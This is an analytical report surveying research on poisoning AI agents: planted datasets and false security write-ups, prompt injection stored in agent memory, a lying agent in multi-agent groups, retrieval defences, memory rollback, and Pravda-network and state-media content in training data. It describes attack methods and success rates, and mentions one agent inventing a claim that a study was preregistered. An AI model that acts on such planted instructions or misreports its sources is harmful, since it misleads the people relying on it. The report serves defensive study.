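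Retrieval explains less of the difference between prompts. With the neutral prompt, agents retrieved the poisoned data in 90.67% of runs and drew a poisoned conclusion in 61.33%. With the critical prompt, they retrieved it in 76.67% and drew a poisoned conclusion in 26.67%. Among runs that retrieved the data, the share with a poisoned conclusion fell from 68% to 35%. If only retrieval had changed, the overall rate of poisoned conclusions would have dropped by about 9 percentage points instead of 35. The critical prompt evidently also made agents disregard the data after retrieving it, often because they judged it statistically unsuited to the question.

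The agents rarely recognised the poisoned data as false. They flagged a problem in 27 of the 450 runs and attributed it to tampering in only four. In some runs, an agent had both the genuine dataset and the poisoned copy but questioned the genuine one, because the poisoned copy's description file criticised the genuine dataset's methods. One agent wrote that the poisoned study had been registered in advance, although the description file did not include this claim. Giving an agent the genuine data may therefore not correct the error if the poisoned source includes an argument against that data.

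Whether the attacker wanted a true finding rejected or exaggerated made no measurable difference to the success rate. The system and the topic mattered more. Attacks fully succeeded in 62% of runs with Gemini, 55% with Claude and 31% with Codex. By topic, the rate ranged from 36% for self-driving cars to 69% for motivation, a new research question on which the models probably had weaker priors.

To keep false data off the public internet, the team stored it in private repositories, gave the agents a search tool that presented these as public, and told them to use it first. The team doubts that this inflated retrieval, since each search returned many datasets, but the 84% figure was measured with that tool, not on the open web. The topics were also social questions on which experts disagree, unlike the question of whether a crane is standing.

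### A claim that nothing on file can disprove

*Poisoned Playbooks* examined what enables an agent to reject a false claim it has read. It tested AI security agents, which look for exploitable flaws in software and consult write-ups by people who have already found some. The researchers wrote false write-ups for 11 practice challenges. In some tests they gave the agent a false write-up directly, so that failing to find it could not be mistaken for rejecting it. In others, the agent had to find it in a collection of 8,651 write-ups.

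The results depended mainly on what evidence could disprove the claim. The table sets them beside invented military examples.

| What could disprove the claim | Result | A comparable military report |
|---|---|---|
| Code or files the agent already has | Agents reliably rejected it | A depot is empty, though stock records show deliveries that morning |
| The model's general knowledge | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones accepted | A loaded cargo ship is moving at 90 knots |
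| Only a look at the running system | Every model tested accepted it | A bridge collapsed last night |

One claim about how a database keeps its log misled Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini when they had no competing evidence. In a full run with tools, the agent rejected the same claim after coming across code that contradicted it.

The pattern held for false claims about 11 real software flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the claims about three famous flaws, which its training data had covered thoroughly, but accepted seven of the eight about flaws published after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, which an earlier model had accepted, by citing specific knowledge of the software. The categories match the outcomes partly because the researchers assigned the categories knowing the outcomes and aimed the false claims about recent flaws at things the agent could not observe. They also withheld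 correct write-ups in some tests. Still, it is hard to see how an agent could refute a claim without any relevant evidence or knowledge.

Most battlefield reports belong in the bottom row. A language model cannot determine whether a bridge fell last night from its training data or by reasoning harder. A planted report would be most effective in the first hours after an event, when it may be the only one. The researchers took 30 to 60 minutes to produce a false write-up, and a false battlefield report would take less time.

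In the experiment, acceptance fell from 100% to about zero on five challenges of the hardest kind when the researchers simply told agents to separate claims they could check from claims they couldn't. But those agents could rely on the source code in front of them, and an agent assessing a port has nothing comparable. It can mark the closure report as unverified, which in the odds example means giving it a factor smaller than three. But it can't check true closure reports either, so if it discounted them all, it would send ships to closed ports.

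The agent needs an outside check, but none of the tested agents tried the equivalent, which was to inspect or probe the running system. Militaries have an advantage because they own sensors that a bot operator cannot write to, but those sensors are already in demand. An adversary who plants enough reports that only sensors can verify could use up the time available for checking.

### When the agent writes the poison down

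*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an early attack that reportedly got its records into memory over 95% of the time and achieved its goal over 70% of the time on most datasets, but notes that the tests largely used idealised settings. Later work has tracked planted records through each stage of an attack.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test, reported in *MemoryDojo*. They planted one text in a single tool result, usually in the agent's first session, then let the agent work through a series of ordinary tasks with no further interference. Using GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, they compared five memory systems that differ in what they save and how they search it. In a tuned version of the attack, another AI model rewrote the planted text to suit each memory system.

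| Memory system | Stored the text | Retrieved it in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Memory design made a large difference even with the same model. Graphiti stored the planted text nearly every time but often failed to return it, because its search returns short statements of fact. In one run the researchers inspected, those statements omitted the planted text. Mem0 stored the text less often, possibly because it extracts facts from a session instead of keeping the whole session. Tuning helped the attacker least against Graphiti.

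These percentages apply to planted instructions, so the experiment tested prompt injection through the agent's memory. False facts may work differently. An agent has less reason to distrust a note that a port is closed, because the note does not look like a command, but the note matters only when somebody asks about that port.

Existing memories gave some protection. When the memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation and the tasks covered several subjects, the planted text affected at most 5% of later tasks, and none in Letta. In Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs. Zou and colleagues' 2.7 million documents gave no comparable protection, probably because their attacker wrote each text for one known question, whereas a planted memory has to compete with other memories in tasks that nobody could foresee.

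Poisoned notes also multiplied, because an agent that retrieved the planted text and acted on it sometimes recorded what it had done. Later searches could then return that record along with the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such notes can make the false instruction look like an established practice.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found corruption in about 55% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Records from tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user. This is a problem for a military staff built of agents, because most of what an agent remembers would come from tools and other agents. The problem is also hard to fix by changing settings. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving a lot and retrieving it readily makes memory useful on long tasks but also easier to poison.

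### One false witness among honest agents

In the port example, a staff of agents might mistake its own repetition for confirmation. Two 2026 experiments tested something similar by adding a liar to a group.

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents different parts of a story in which people move an object around. No agent saw everything, but together they had enough to work out where the object ended up. When all five were honest, most of the group reached the right answer in 72.5% of runs. When one of the two agents who had seen the last move lied about it, the figure fell to 14.2%. In about half of the failures, most of the group chose the wrong place, and the rest ended without agreement.

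Some of that disagreement may have been reasonable. In a third of the stories, the liar invented a later move that nobody else claimed to have seen, and the others could not rule it out. The wrong majorities are harder to excuse because a second witness told the truth throughout. The remaining agents endorsed the liar's account in 71% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25%.

Removing a lying witness after one statement helped little. In a test with GPT-5.5, groups whose witness left before testifying found the truth in 77.5% of runs, so they did not need that witness's testimony. Groups whose witness lied once and then left found it in about 31%. Honest agents kept repeating the lie. Blocking a hostile account after its report has circulated may therefore achieve much less than blocking it before.

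The researchers also added three observers with no evidence of their own to the discussion. Wrong majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell too. The observers mostly turned false agreement into uncertainty. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a strike recommendation, where a wrong answer can kill civilians, but not when the attacker's target is running out of ammunition.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a setting closer to the one bots operate in on the open web. One agent promoted a false claim to five honest agents and published articles on a simulated web that all of them could search. Honest agents that accepted the claim published articles too. Without this exposure, the ten models tested accepted between 0% and 9% of the 540 false claims when asked directly. After ten rounds of interaction,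 average acceptance ranged from 35% to 95%.

Increasing the number of liars to five raised acceptance only slightly, from 84.4% to 88.5%, in a group with five honest agents. In tests on two small models, acceptance five rounds after the liar withdrew was still within one percentage point of its previous level, because the articles and the agents' private notes remained.

All 540 claims were about invented things that the simulated web had never mentioned. The honest agents were therefore in the situation described in the bottom row of the *Poisoned Playbooks* table, where no source could contradict the lie. A false claim about a busy port would meet more opposition, because dozens of real sources report on it daily, but one about a fishing harbour that nobody had written about before a war made it useful might meet as little as the claims in this test.

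### Older and newer models

The success rates in these experiments do not form a simple trend over time, because the 97% from 2024 and the 49.56% from 2026 come from different tasks, and the later attacker knew much less. Comparisons within one experiment are safer. In Yu and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 35% of the false claims, Claude Opus 5 40% and GPT-5.5 50%. The older Llama and Qwen models and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted between 68% and 95%.

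Newer commercial models were more resistant, but size alone did not explain this. Among three Qwen models of the same generation, acceptance of false claims rose from 85% to 94.5% as the models grew from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The paper suggests that a model with more knowledge has more ways to reconcile a false claim with that knowledge. Claude Opus 5 also did slightly worse than the smaller Sonnet 5.

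None of these experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models that did best in Shao and colleagues' test. Those models may resist false claims better than these figures suggest, but probably not when they have no way to check the claims.

### Defences that change how documents count

Several defences limit how much any single document can influence the answer. RobustRAG (2024) has the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), RobustRAG's designers proved that the final answer stays accurate if the attacker supplies no more than a set number of the documents, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

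*PRA-RAG* (2026) works with groups of documents instead, and looks for a group whose meaning sits near the centre of the others. The arithmetic of groups shows what such a method is up against. If a search returns *K* documents, of which ε are false, and the system forms every possible group of *n*, the share of groups with no false document is

$$\frac{\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}}{\binom{K}{n}}$$

When ten documents are read in groups of three, one false document leaves 70% of the groups clean, two leave 47%, and five leave 8%. These figures are pessimistic, because a group with one false document may still point to the right answer. Reading the documents one at a time reduces the effect, because two false documents out of ten then affect only two answers. But some questions need documents read together. For example, one page may give the depth of a harbour and another the draught of the ship.

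Every guarantee of this kind assumes that most of the retrieved documents are unpoisoned, and bot operators work by breaking that assumption. Chen and colleagues argue that separating documents would hardly stop their attack, since it can ensure that all the retrieved records are poisoned. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), which defends at the search stage, acknowledges that its defences may fail when the false document is itself a good match for the question. A well-written false news report about a port would be a good match for a question about that port.

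According to *ShieldRAG* (2026), TrustRAG looks for clusters of suspiciously similar documents, and Astute RAG compares documents with information from the model's training. TrustRAG should catch copies with few changes, but it might miss the rewrites that defeated Metales and colleagues' text-matching tool. Astute RAG cannot help with reports of events that happened after the model was trained.

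Source weighting seems more promising for a military. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) favors better sources by sampling documents according to their search rank or a reliability score, and keeps a guarantee that holds with high probability. A bot operator can try to raise a page's rank on the open web, but a military could instead base the weights on its own grading of sources, with a recent satellite image graded far above an anonymous news site. The weights would be only as good as that grading, and an account that had posted accurately for months might have earned a high grade.

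*Distributed Denial of Science* got the best measured result with a simpler defence, telling agents to audit each dataset before using it. The agents checked whether credible papers cite the dataset, how many people have downloaded or endorsed it, whether its statistics look odd, whether it agrees with related datasets, and whether someone might have manipulated it. With the audit, the attack never fully succeeded in 150 runs, and agents flagged the poisoning in 77% of them. When agents were only told to be rigorous and sceptical, the attack still fully succeeded in 16.67% of runs. The audit wrongly advised against genuine data in three cases, each because of real oddities in the data.

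That result is encouraging, but the attackers had not prepared for the audit. A bot operator who knew about it could inflate download counts and publish several related datasets that agreed with one another. Simpler precautions did little in Yu and colleagues' experiment. A reminder to think independently lowered acceptance of the false claim only from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labelling honest pages as official did even less. Correcting the specific claim worked better, even after it had spread. Articles refuting it lowered acceptance to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent lowered it to 27.8%, but such corrections require someone to know that the claim is false.

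### Cleaning a poisoned memory

Rollback returns an agent's memory to an earlier state or removes chosen entries. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how well an agent recovered from corruption or what the recovery required.

*memorywire* (2026), from about the same time, does measure recovery. Its authors planted 30 false entries in a memory and scored each clean-up method as follows:

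$$RC = \frac{2 \times ER \times UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

*ER* measures how much of the poison the method removed, *UR* how much useful memory it kept, and *RR* how well it stopped the poison from returning. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does wiping the whole memory. A tool that scans entries for suspicious content scored only 0.036 because it looks for hidden commands and leaked secrets, not plausible false facts. Recording where each entry came from helped recovery most. This finding makes sense, because a defender who discovers a hostile website can then delete every entry that came from it. However, the same team designed both the memory format and the test, so an outside trial would be useful.

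Without such records, a defender can trace a harmful output back to the memory entries that caused it. *MemAudit* (2026) does this and also looks for entries that fit poorly with the rest. Removing the entries it identified cut attack success substantially. However, the method starts from harm that someone has already noticed, so it may miss attacks with subtler effects, such as sending a ship to the second-best port.

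Pulipaka and colleagues found that instructions telling an assistant to be careful with its memory worked inconsistently. They could usually detect their attack from a model's internal activity, but a detector built for one model did worse on another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a repair method that traces which actions depended on a bad entry and redoes only those, but some errors still came back. Another method restores an earlier version of the whole memory but cannot undo effects outside it, such as a convoy already sent north on the agent's advice.

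### What carries over to a closed network

Some military systems keep their models away from the open web. Defense News reports that the US Army uses a tool called Ask Sage, which lets users restrict the data that commercial models can read and isolates Army data from outside sources. Liav Caspi, a former member of Israel's cyberwarfare unit, told the outlet that an injected command in such a system is like a spy locked in one room who cannot carry anything out. This isolation works well against theft, but a false report inside the system can still mislead the people who use it.

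The laboratory success rates do not transfer to a closed military network, where an outsider cannot upload a dataset and wait for a search to find it. The false report has to arrive through a commercial feed, an intercepted message or an analyst who copies it in, and each of these may drop or alter it. A feed that kept only the numbers, for example, would discard the persuasive description files used in *Distributed Denial of Science*. The 59% success rate among cases where the poisoned dataset was retrieved is a better starting point for a military estimate than the overall 49.56%, because it does not depend on the search finding the dataset. It was still measured on questions and data that differ from those in military use.

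The test results on what happens after a false report gets in should carry over much better to a classified network, because saved notes, summaries and messages between agents work the same way there and the attacker does not need to be present. Isolation could make matters worse in one respect, since a closed collection may hold a single report on a minor port, with nothing to contradict it, where the open web would have held ten.

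The five-part audit would also lose some of its checks on a classified network, which has no public download counts and few academic papers that cite a port report. But the two checks that best predicted whether an agent would rate the data as high-risk were agreement with related datasets and simple statistical oddities. An agent can run both inside a closed network if someone has stored independent data there to compare.

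## Falsified data observed outside the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers plant false data and watch how the agent uses it, but outside the laboratory they can usually see only what an adversary publishes. The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. The network has no known connection to any military AI agent.

Accounts of the network often conflate four claims: that it publishes a vast amount, that its pages are in the archives used to train models, that models repeat its content, and that its makers built it to corrupt AI. The volume is well documented, and some of its pages are well documented in one major archive. The evidence that models repeat its content is mixed, and the evidence that it was built to corrupt AI is circumstantial.

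### What the network publishes

In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, revealed the network. It called the sites Portal Kombat and traced them to TigerWeb, an IT firm in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. The Finnish company CheckFirst has collected more than 15 million of their articles, from 88 websites in 47 languages (Nelly P., 2026, *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*).

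The sites produce no original content. They copy Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites, and rely heavily on machine translation. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, that the sites publish 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about seven a minute. Only automation could sustain that rate. The sites therefore fit the definition of adversarial bots, although some of what they carry is ordinary news.

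Researchers disagree about when the network began. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, dates it to April 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, traces it to 2014 and treats a Crimean news site as its first version.

In DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), Lesplingart and Châtelet counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Most led to the network's early Crimean site. About 79% of the links were on the Russian and Ukrainian Wikipedias, and only 133 were on the English Wikipedia.

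The count does not show who added the links. Lesplingart and Châtelet infer a strategy from the timing and subjects of the links, but an editor looking for a source on a local election in Crimea might have used one of the network's sites without knowing who ran it. Many of the Ukrainian pages documented Russian military losses, which a Kremlin operation would seem to have little reason to promote. Some links also serve to expose the network, as on X, where users who wrote fact-checking notes cited its sites mostly to debunk them.

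### What is in the training archives

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive that releases a new copy of part of the web each month. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) compared the English Pravda site's own list of its pages with the archive's index. The archive held 37 of the site's pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

Each monthly release contains about 2 billion items, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one release, or one page in 50,000. But the pages accumulated over about a year, and they make up roughly 0.00017% of twelve releases, or one page in 600,000. This estimate is approximate because successive releases share some pages, and it leaves out the network's other languages.

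DFRLab predicts that this concentration "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" and cites the 250-document study, in which models produced gibberish after a trigger rather than slanted answers. The prediction may be right for subjects that few other sites cover, but for the war in Ukraine as a whole, 40,000 pages compete with an enormous amount of other reporting.

To find out whether a model had learned such material, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weights model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. A base model has not had the later training that turns it into a chatbot, so it tends to complete text instead of answering. The model reproduced one article almost word for word. That article came from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, rather than the Pravda network. It was a January 2023 piece about supposed American biological laboratories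 in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. DFRLab could learn little about Pravda from the test because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

Text that an operation publishes may not be archived or learned by a model, as two other operations show. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built pages that load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive saved empty pages. Press releases on Glassbridge sites did not have this problem, and the model reproduced one for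 a Chinese state documentary nearly verbatim.

A model that can recite an article also doesn't necessarily treat its claims as true. It may complete the RT article from its first sentence but still answer no when asked whether the laboratories exist.

*The Digital Poisoners* reports a much larger count. Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion non-English Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains associated with the network, and nearly 2 million documents from 2024 matched. However, Brandizzi classed only about 2.68% of all the matches as hardcore propaganda, and the domain list may have included unrelated sites. *Pravda* means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and established newspapers in Slovakia and Ukraine use it in their names. Ukrainian and Slovak documents made up two-thirds of the matches, and about 880,000 matches were from 2020, before the network launched, according to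 NewsGuard.

Brandizzi also found 30 matches per million documents in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, and 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi sees this as a sign that filters miss subtle propaganda, but it could equally mean that the filters correctly rated genuine newspapers as high quality.

### How often chatbots repeat it

The most quoted number about the network is NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

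NewsGuard's average combines honest questions with deliberate attempts to get a false answer, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each. It also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda article, so most of the repetitions came without such a link. Two of the ten chatbots did not cite sources at all. A chatbot that repeated a claim did not necessarily get it from the Pravda network, because the network copies its stories from elsewhere and the chatbot could have found the claim at the original source.

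NewsGuard's follow-up, *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), gave a figure of 24%, which included cases in which the chatbot failed to respond. Counted the same way, the figure in the first audit was about 52%. If the two sets of claims were similarly hard, the chatbots had improved by much more than a comparison of 33% with 24% suggests.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts and ran their own audit. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited the network, and four did both.

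The percentages are correct, but the failures were unevenly distributed among the chatbots. Based on the rates given for each chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and Microsoft's Copilot produced nearly all the citations of Pravda. The 416 answers also provide little more information about the range of possible questions than 13 prompts can, because most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time they received the same prompt.

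Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects that reputable sources barely cover. All 34 citations came from ten narrowly worded prompts, and none from the three about widely debunked claims. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, its sites should have appeared across all kinds of prompts. This is reasonable evidence against a general corruption of the models. It is weaker evidence against retrieval poisoning, because an attacker who publishes a false page on a subject no other page covers would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt it here because the network copies both popular and obscure stories.

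Intent matters less to someone defending a military agent. If the only page about a fishing harbour is false, the agent may give the wrong answer whether or not an adversary planned it.

### Why later audits disagree

Audits in 2026 produced rates from below 10% to about 70%. Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe the largest, published in December in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. In July the British think tank Demos tested claims made by a sanctioned Russian organisation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group; InternetUA summarises the results. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately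 chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 false claims, each put three ways | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts based on false claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
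| GDI | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% for two models |
| Greene and Shapiro | Questions generated from propaganda themes | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Much of the disagreement comes from which questions were asked and what counted as a failure. GDI's figure drops sharply if only answers that present a claim as true count as failures. Mistral Large did so in 48% of the answers that repeated a claim, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. Those answers make up about 34% of all Mistral's answers about contested or false claims and about 20% of Claude's. These rates are still well above Greene and Shapiro's, as the data-void explanation would predict.

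Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Their larger audit gives a much better estimate of what an ordinary user would encounter, and it found even lower failure rates for questions that did not come from propaganda. But an average over thousands of questions can hide a high failure rate on a few obscure ones, and an adversary would care about those few when choosing where to place a false report.

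### A village that had not fallen

One of GDI's questions, similar to one an intelligence analyst might ask, was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. According to GDI, it had not. Russia's defence ministry said it had, and Russian state media carried the statement, but mainstream outlets did not cover it.

Mistral answered yes, named the ministry as its source and added no warning. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and reported finding no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitoring groups. An analyst could use Claude's answer safely because it identifies the single origin of several reports, which avoids the counting problem from the port example.

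Mistral's answers also varied over eight attempts, from reports that it found no evidence of a capture to claims that the capture was settled fact. A staff that tested the agent once and got the cautious answer would have had a false sense of security.

GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Other copies of a claim may remain available after a site is blocked. GDI also found that Claude sometimes read pages without citing them, so an audit that counts only cited links will miss part of what influenced an answer.

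### Openly Russian sources in Russian-language searches

The Pravda network may be getting more attention than its share of the problem justifies. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Pravda sites accounted for 1% of the citations to sources owned or influenced by hostile states. Russia's official media and institutions accounted for most of the rest.

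The assistants cited at least one such source in 34.6% of their Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the vote, so the study attributes the citations mainly to how the assistants search rather than to a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which the data-void explanation does not predict. The two findings may be compatible, since Alyukov and colleagues studied the covert network in English, while the sources in the Riga study were mostly official outlets in Russian. Either way, a military agent that researches an adversary in the adversary's language is probably more exposed to such sources than one that searches in English. It also has good reason to read them, because official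 Russian statements are useful evidence of what Russia wants people to think.

### State media in training and retrieval data

Training data contain far more text from state media than from the Pravda network. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026), Li, Haider and colleagues extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a large filtered collection of web text for training models. Russian outlets alone supplied 8.26 million English pages, about 200 times DFRLab's count for the English Pravda site, although the two counts cover different periods. State media from all countries together made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of each English crawl.

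Within that small share, the proportion of pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The jump at the end happened because independent public broadcasters began to block web crawlers in 2024, not because of a propaganda offensive. The number of pages from these broadcasters fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

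State outlets account for a far larger share of web pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 5.9% in Pashto. Not all of these pages are under state editorial control; in Pashto, fewer than a third are. A model's training data in these languages contains less other material to offset a government's version of events.

Li and colleagues also tested retrieval by asking four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to and supplying articles from the claimants' state media. Agreement with Wikipedia, the answer key, fell in eight of 16 settings, rose in two and stayed about the same in six. Agreement rose in seven of eight settings when the models retrieved Wikipedia articles instead, but the choice of answer key favours Wikipedia in this comparison. Mixing the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages but not more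 accurate. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are old, and Li and colleagues leave newer ones to later work.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such text changes a model. Waight's team compared a Chinese-language training collection with known texts that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Li and colleagues put state media at only 0.2% of Chinese web pages. The two teams used different collections and different methods. Li's team counted pages on state outlets' own websites, which misses official text reprinted elsewhere, whereas Waight's team matched the wording wherever it appeared.

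Waight and colleagues then gave an older open-weights model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, additional training on this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This shows that the documents caused the change in that model, but the experiment did not test their effect when scattered through trillions of words of other text, as they would be in ordinary pretraining. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Human raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons, but differences between the languages other than state media could also contribute to this result.

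A government that controls its press for domestic reasons also influences AI models trained on that press, even if nobody intends to poison them.

### How one developer filtered it out

The Latvian company Tilde filtered disinformation out of the training data for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) describes two steps. Tilde first blocked web domains on lists of disinformation and sanctioned sources, including the Pravda network. Problematic Russian text remained, so the company used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

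Filtering by domain list is precise and takes few resources, but NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains and that its stories also appear at their original sources. The topic filter catches copies on unknown sites, but it also deletes truthful Russian-language writing on the same subjects. That could be a serious loss for a model meant to help officers understand a war with Russia. The filter applied only to Russian text, so a copy translated into another language could still get through from an unlisted site.

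Neither step protects an agent that searches the web after training. A military would have to filter its retrieval sources separately, and it could not exclude everything about war.

### Did the makers intend to corrupt AI?

DFRLab writes that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain models. The main argument is that the sites have hardly any readers. NewsGuard reports averages of 955 monthly visitors for one English-language site and 43 followers for the network's Telegram channels. Somebody is paying to publish millions of articles that few people read, so the articles may be meant for machines. The sites also give crawlers a full directory of their pages, and VIGINUM found deliberate efforts to raise their search rankings.

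John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, stated such an aim most clearly when he told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has carried false stories that Dougan promoted, but NewsGuard does not show that he runs it or speaks for TigerWeb.

Each piece of evidence has another possible explanation. Directories and search optimisation are normal for sites that want human visitors from Google. Copying RT under new names also gets around the EU's restrictions on RT. A contractor paid by volume has a reason to publish millions of articles even if nobody reads them, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Influencing AI seems a plausible aim, perhaps one of several, but an internal document or a defector's account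 would be much better evidence of it than web traffic.

### Agents reading other agents

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post and comment after people register them and give them instructions. It gives a limited view of what happens when agents read each other's posts. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) studied 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments by about 94,000 agents in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*. They used a language model to label political propaganda and checked its labels against those of two human experts.

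About 1% of posts were political propaganda. Of the 1,402 agents that posted any, ten wrote 24% of those posts and fifty wrote 49%. Some agents repeated nearly the same message within a community or across several. A small bot operation would look like this, but an enthusiastic owner with odd instructions could produce the same pattern.

The propaganda did not spread much through replies. Under the propaganda posts, 69% of comments were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6% were political propaganda, compared with 2.1% under ordinary posts. Jose and colleagues also cite Williams and Ferdinand, who found that Moltbook's agents mostly broadcast and seldom responded to one another.

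This seems more reassuring than Yu and colleagues' simulation, in which honest agents accepted and republished most of a liar's claims, but the two studies measured different things. An agent can reply neutrally to a false post and still save it to memory. A dull, false report, such as one that a port has closed, would also not have counted as propaganda. Some of Moltbook's agents may be people posing as agents, and one person may control many agents, so the site cannot show how a group of independent agents behaves, let alone a military staff of agents with assigned tasks.

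### False ships, positions and images

Operational data contains clearer cases of deliberate falsification. In June 2021, public ship-tracking sites showed two NATO warships, Britain's HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen*, approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. USNI News, an American naval news service, reported at the time that live webcams showed both ships still in harbour at Odesa. Somebody had fed false position messages into the tracking system. The analyst Bjorn Bergman later found similar false tracks for nearly a hundred warships and used satellite images to confirm that some of the ships were elsewhere.

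Interference with satellite navigation can falsify ship positions without anyone forging a message. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. A spoofed receiver calculates the wrong position, and the ship's transmitter broadcasts it. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, interference around the Strait of Hormuz made ships appear in impossible places, including on land. These false positions share one cause, so, like the four posts about the port, they are not independent reports.

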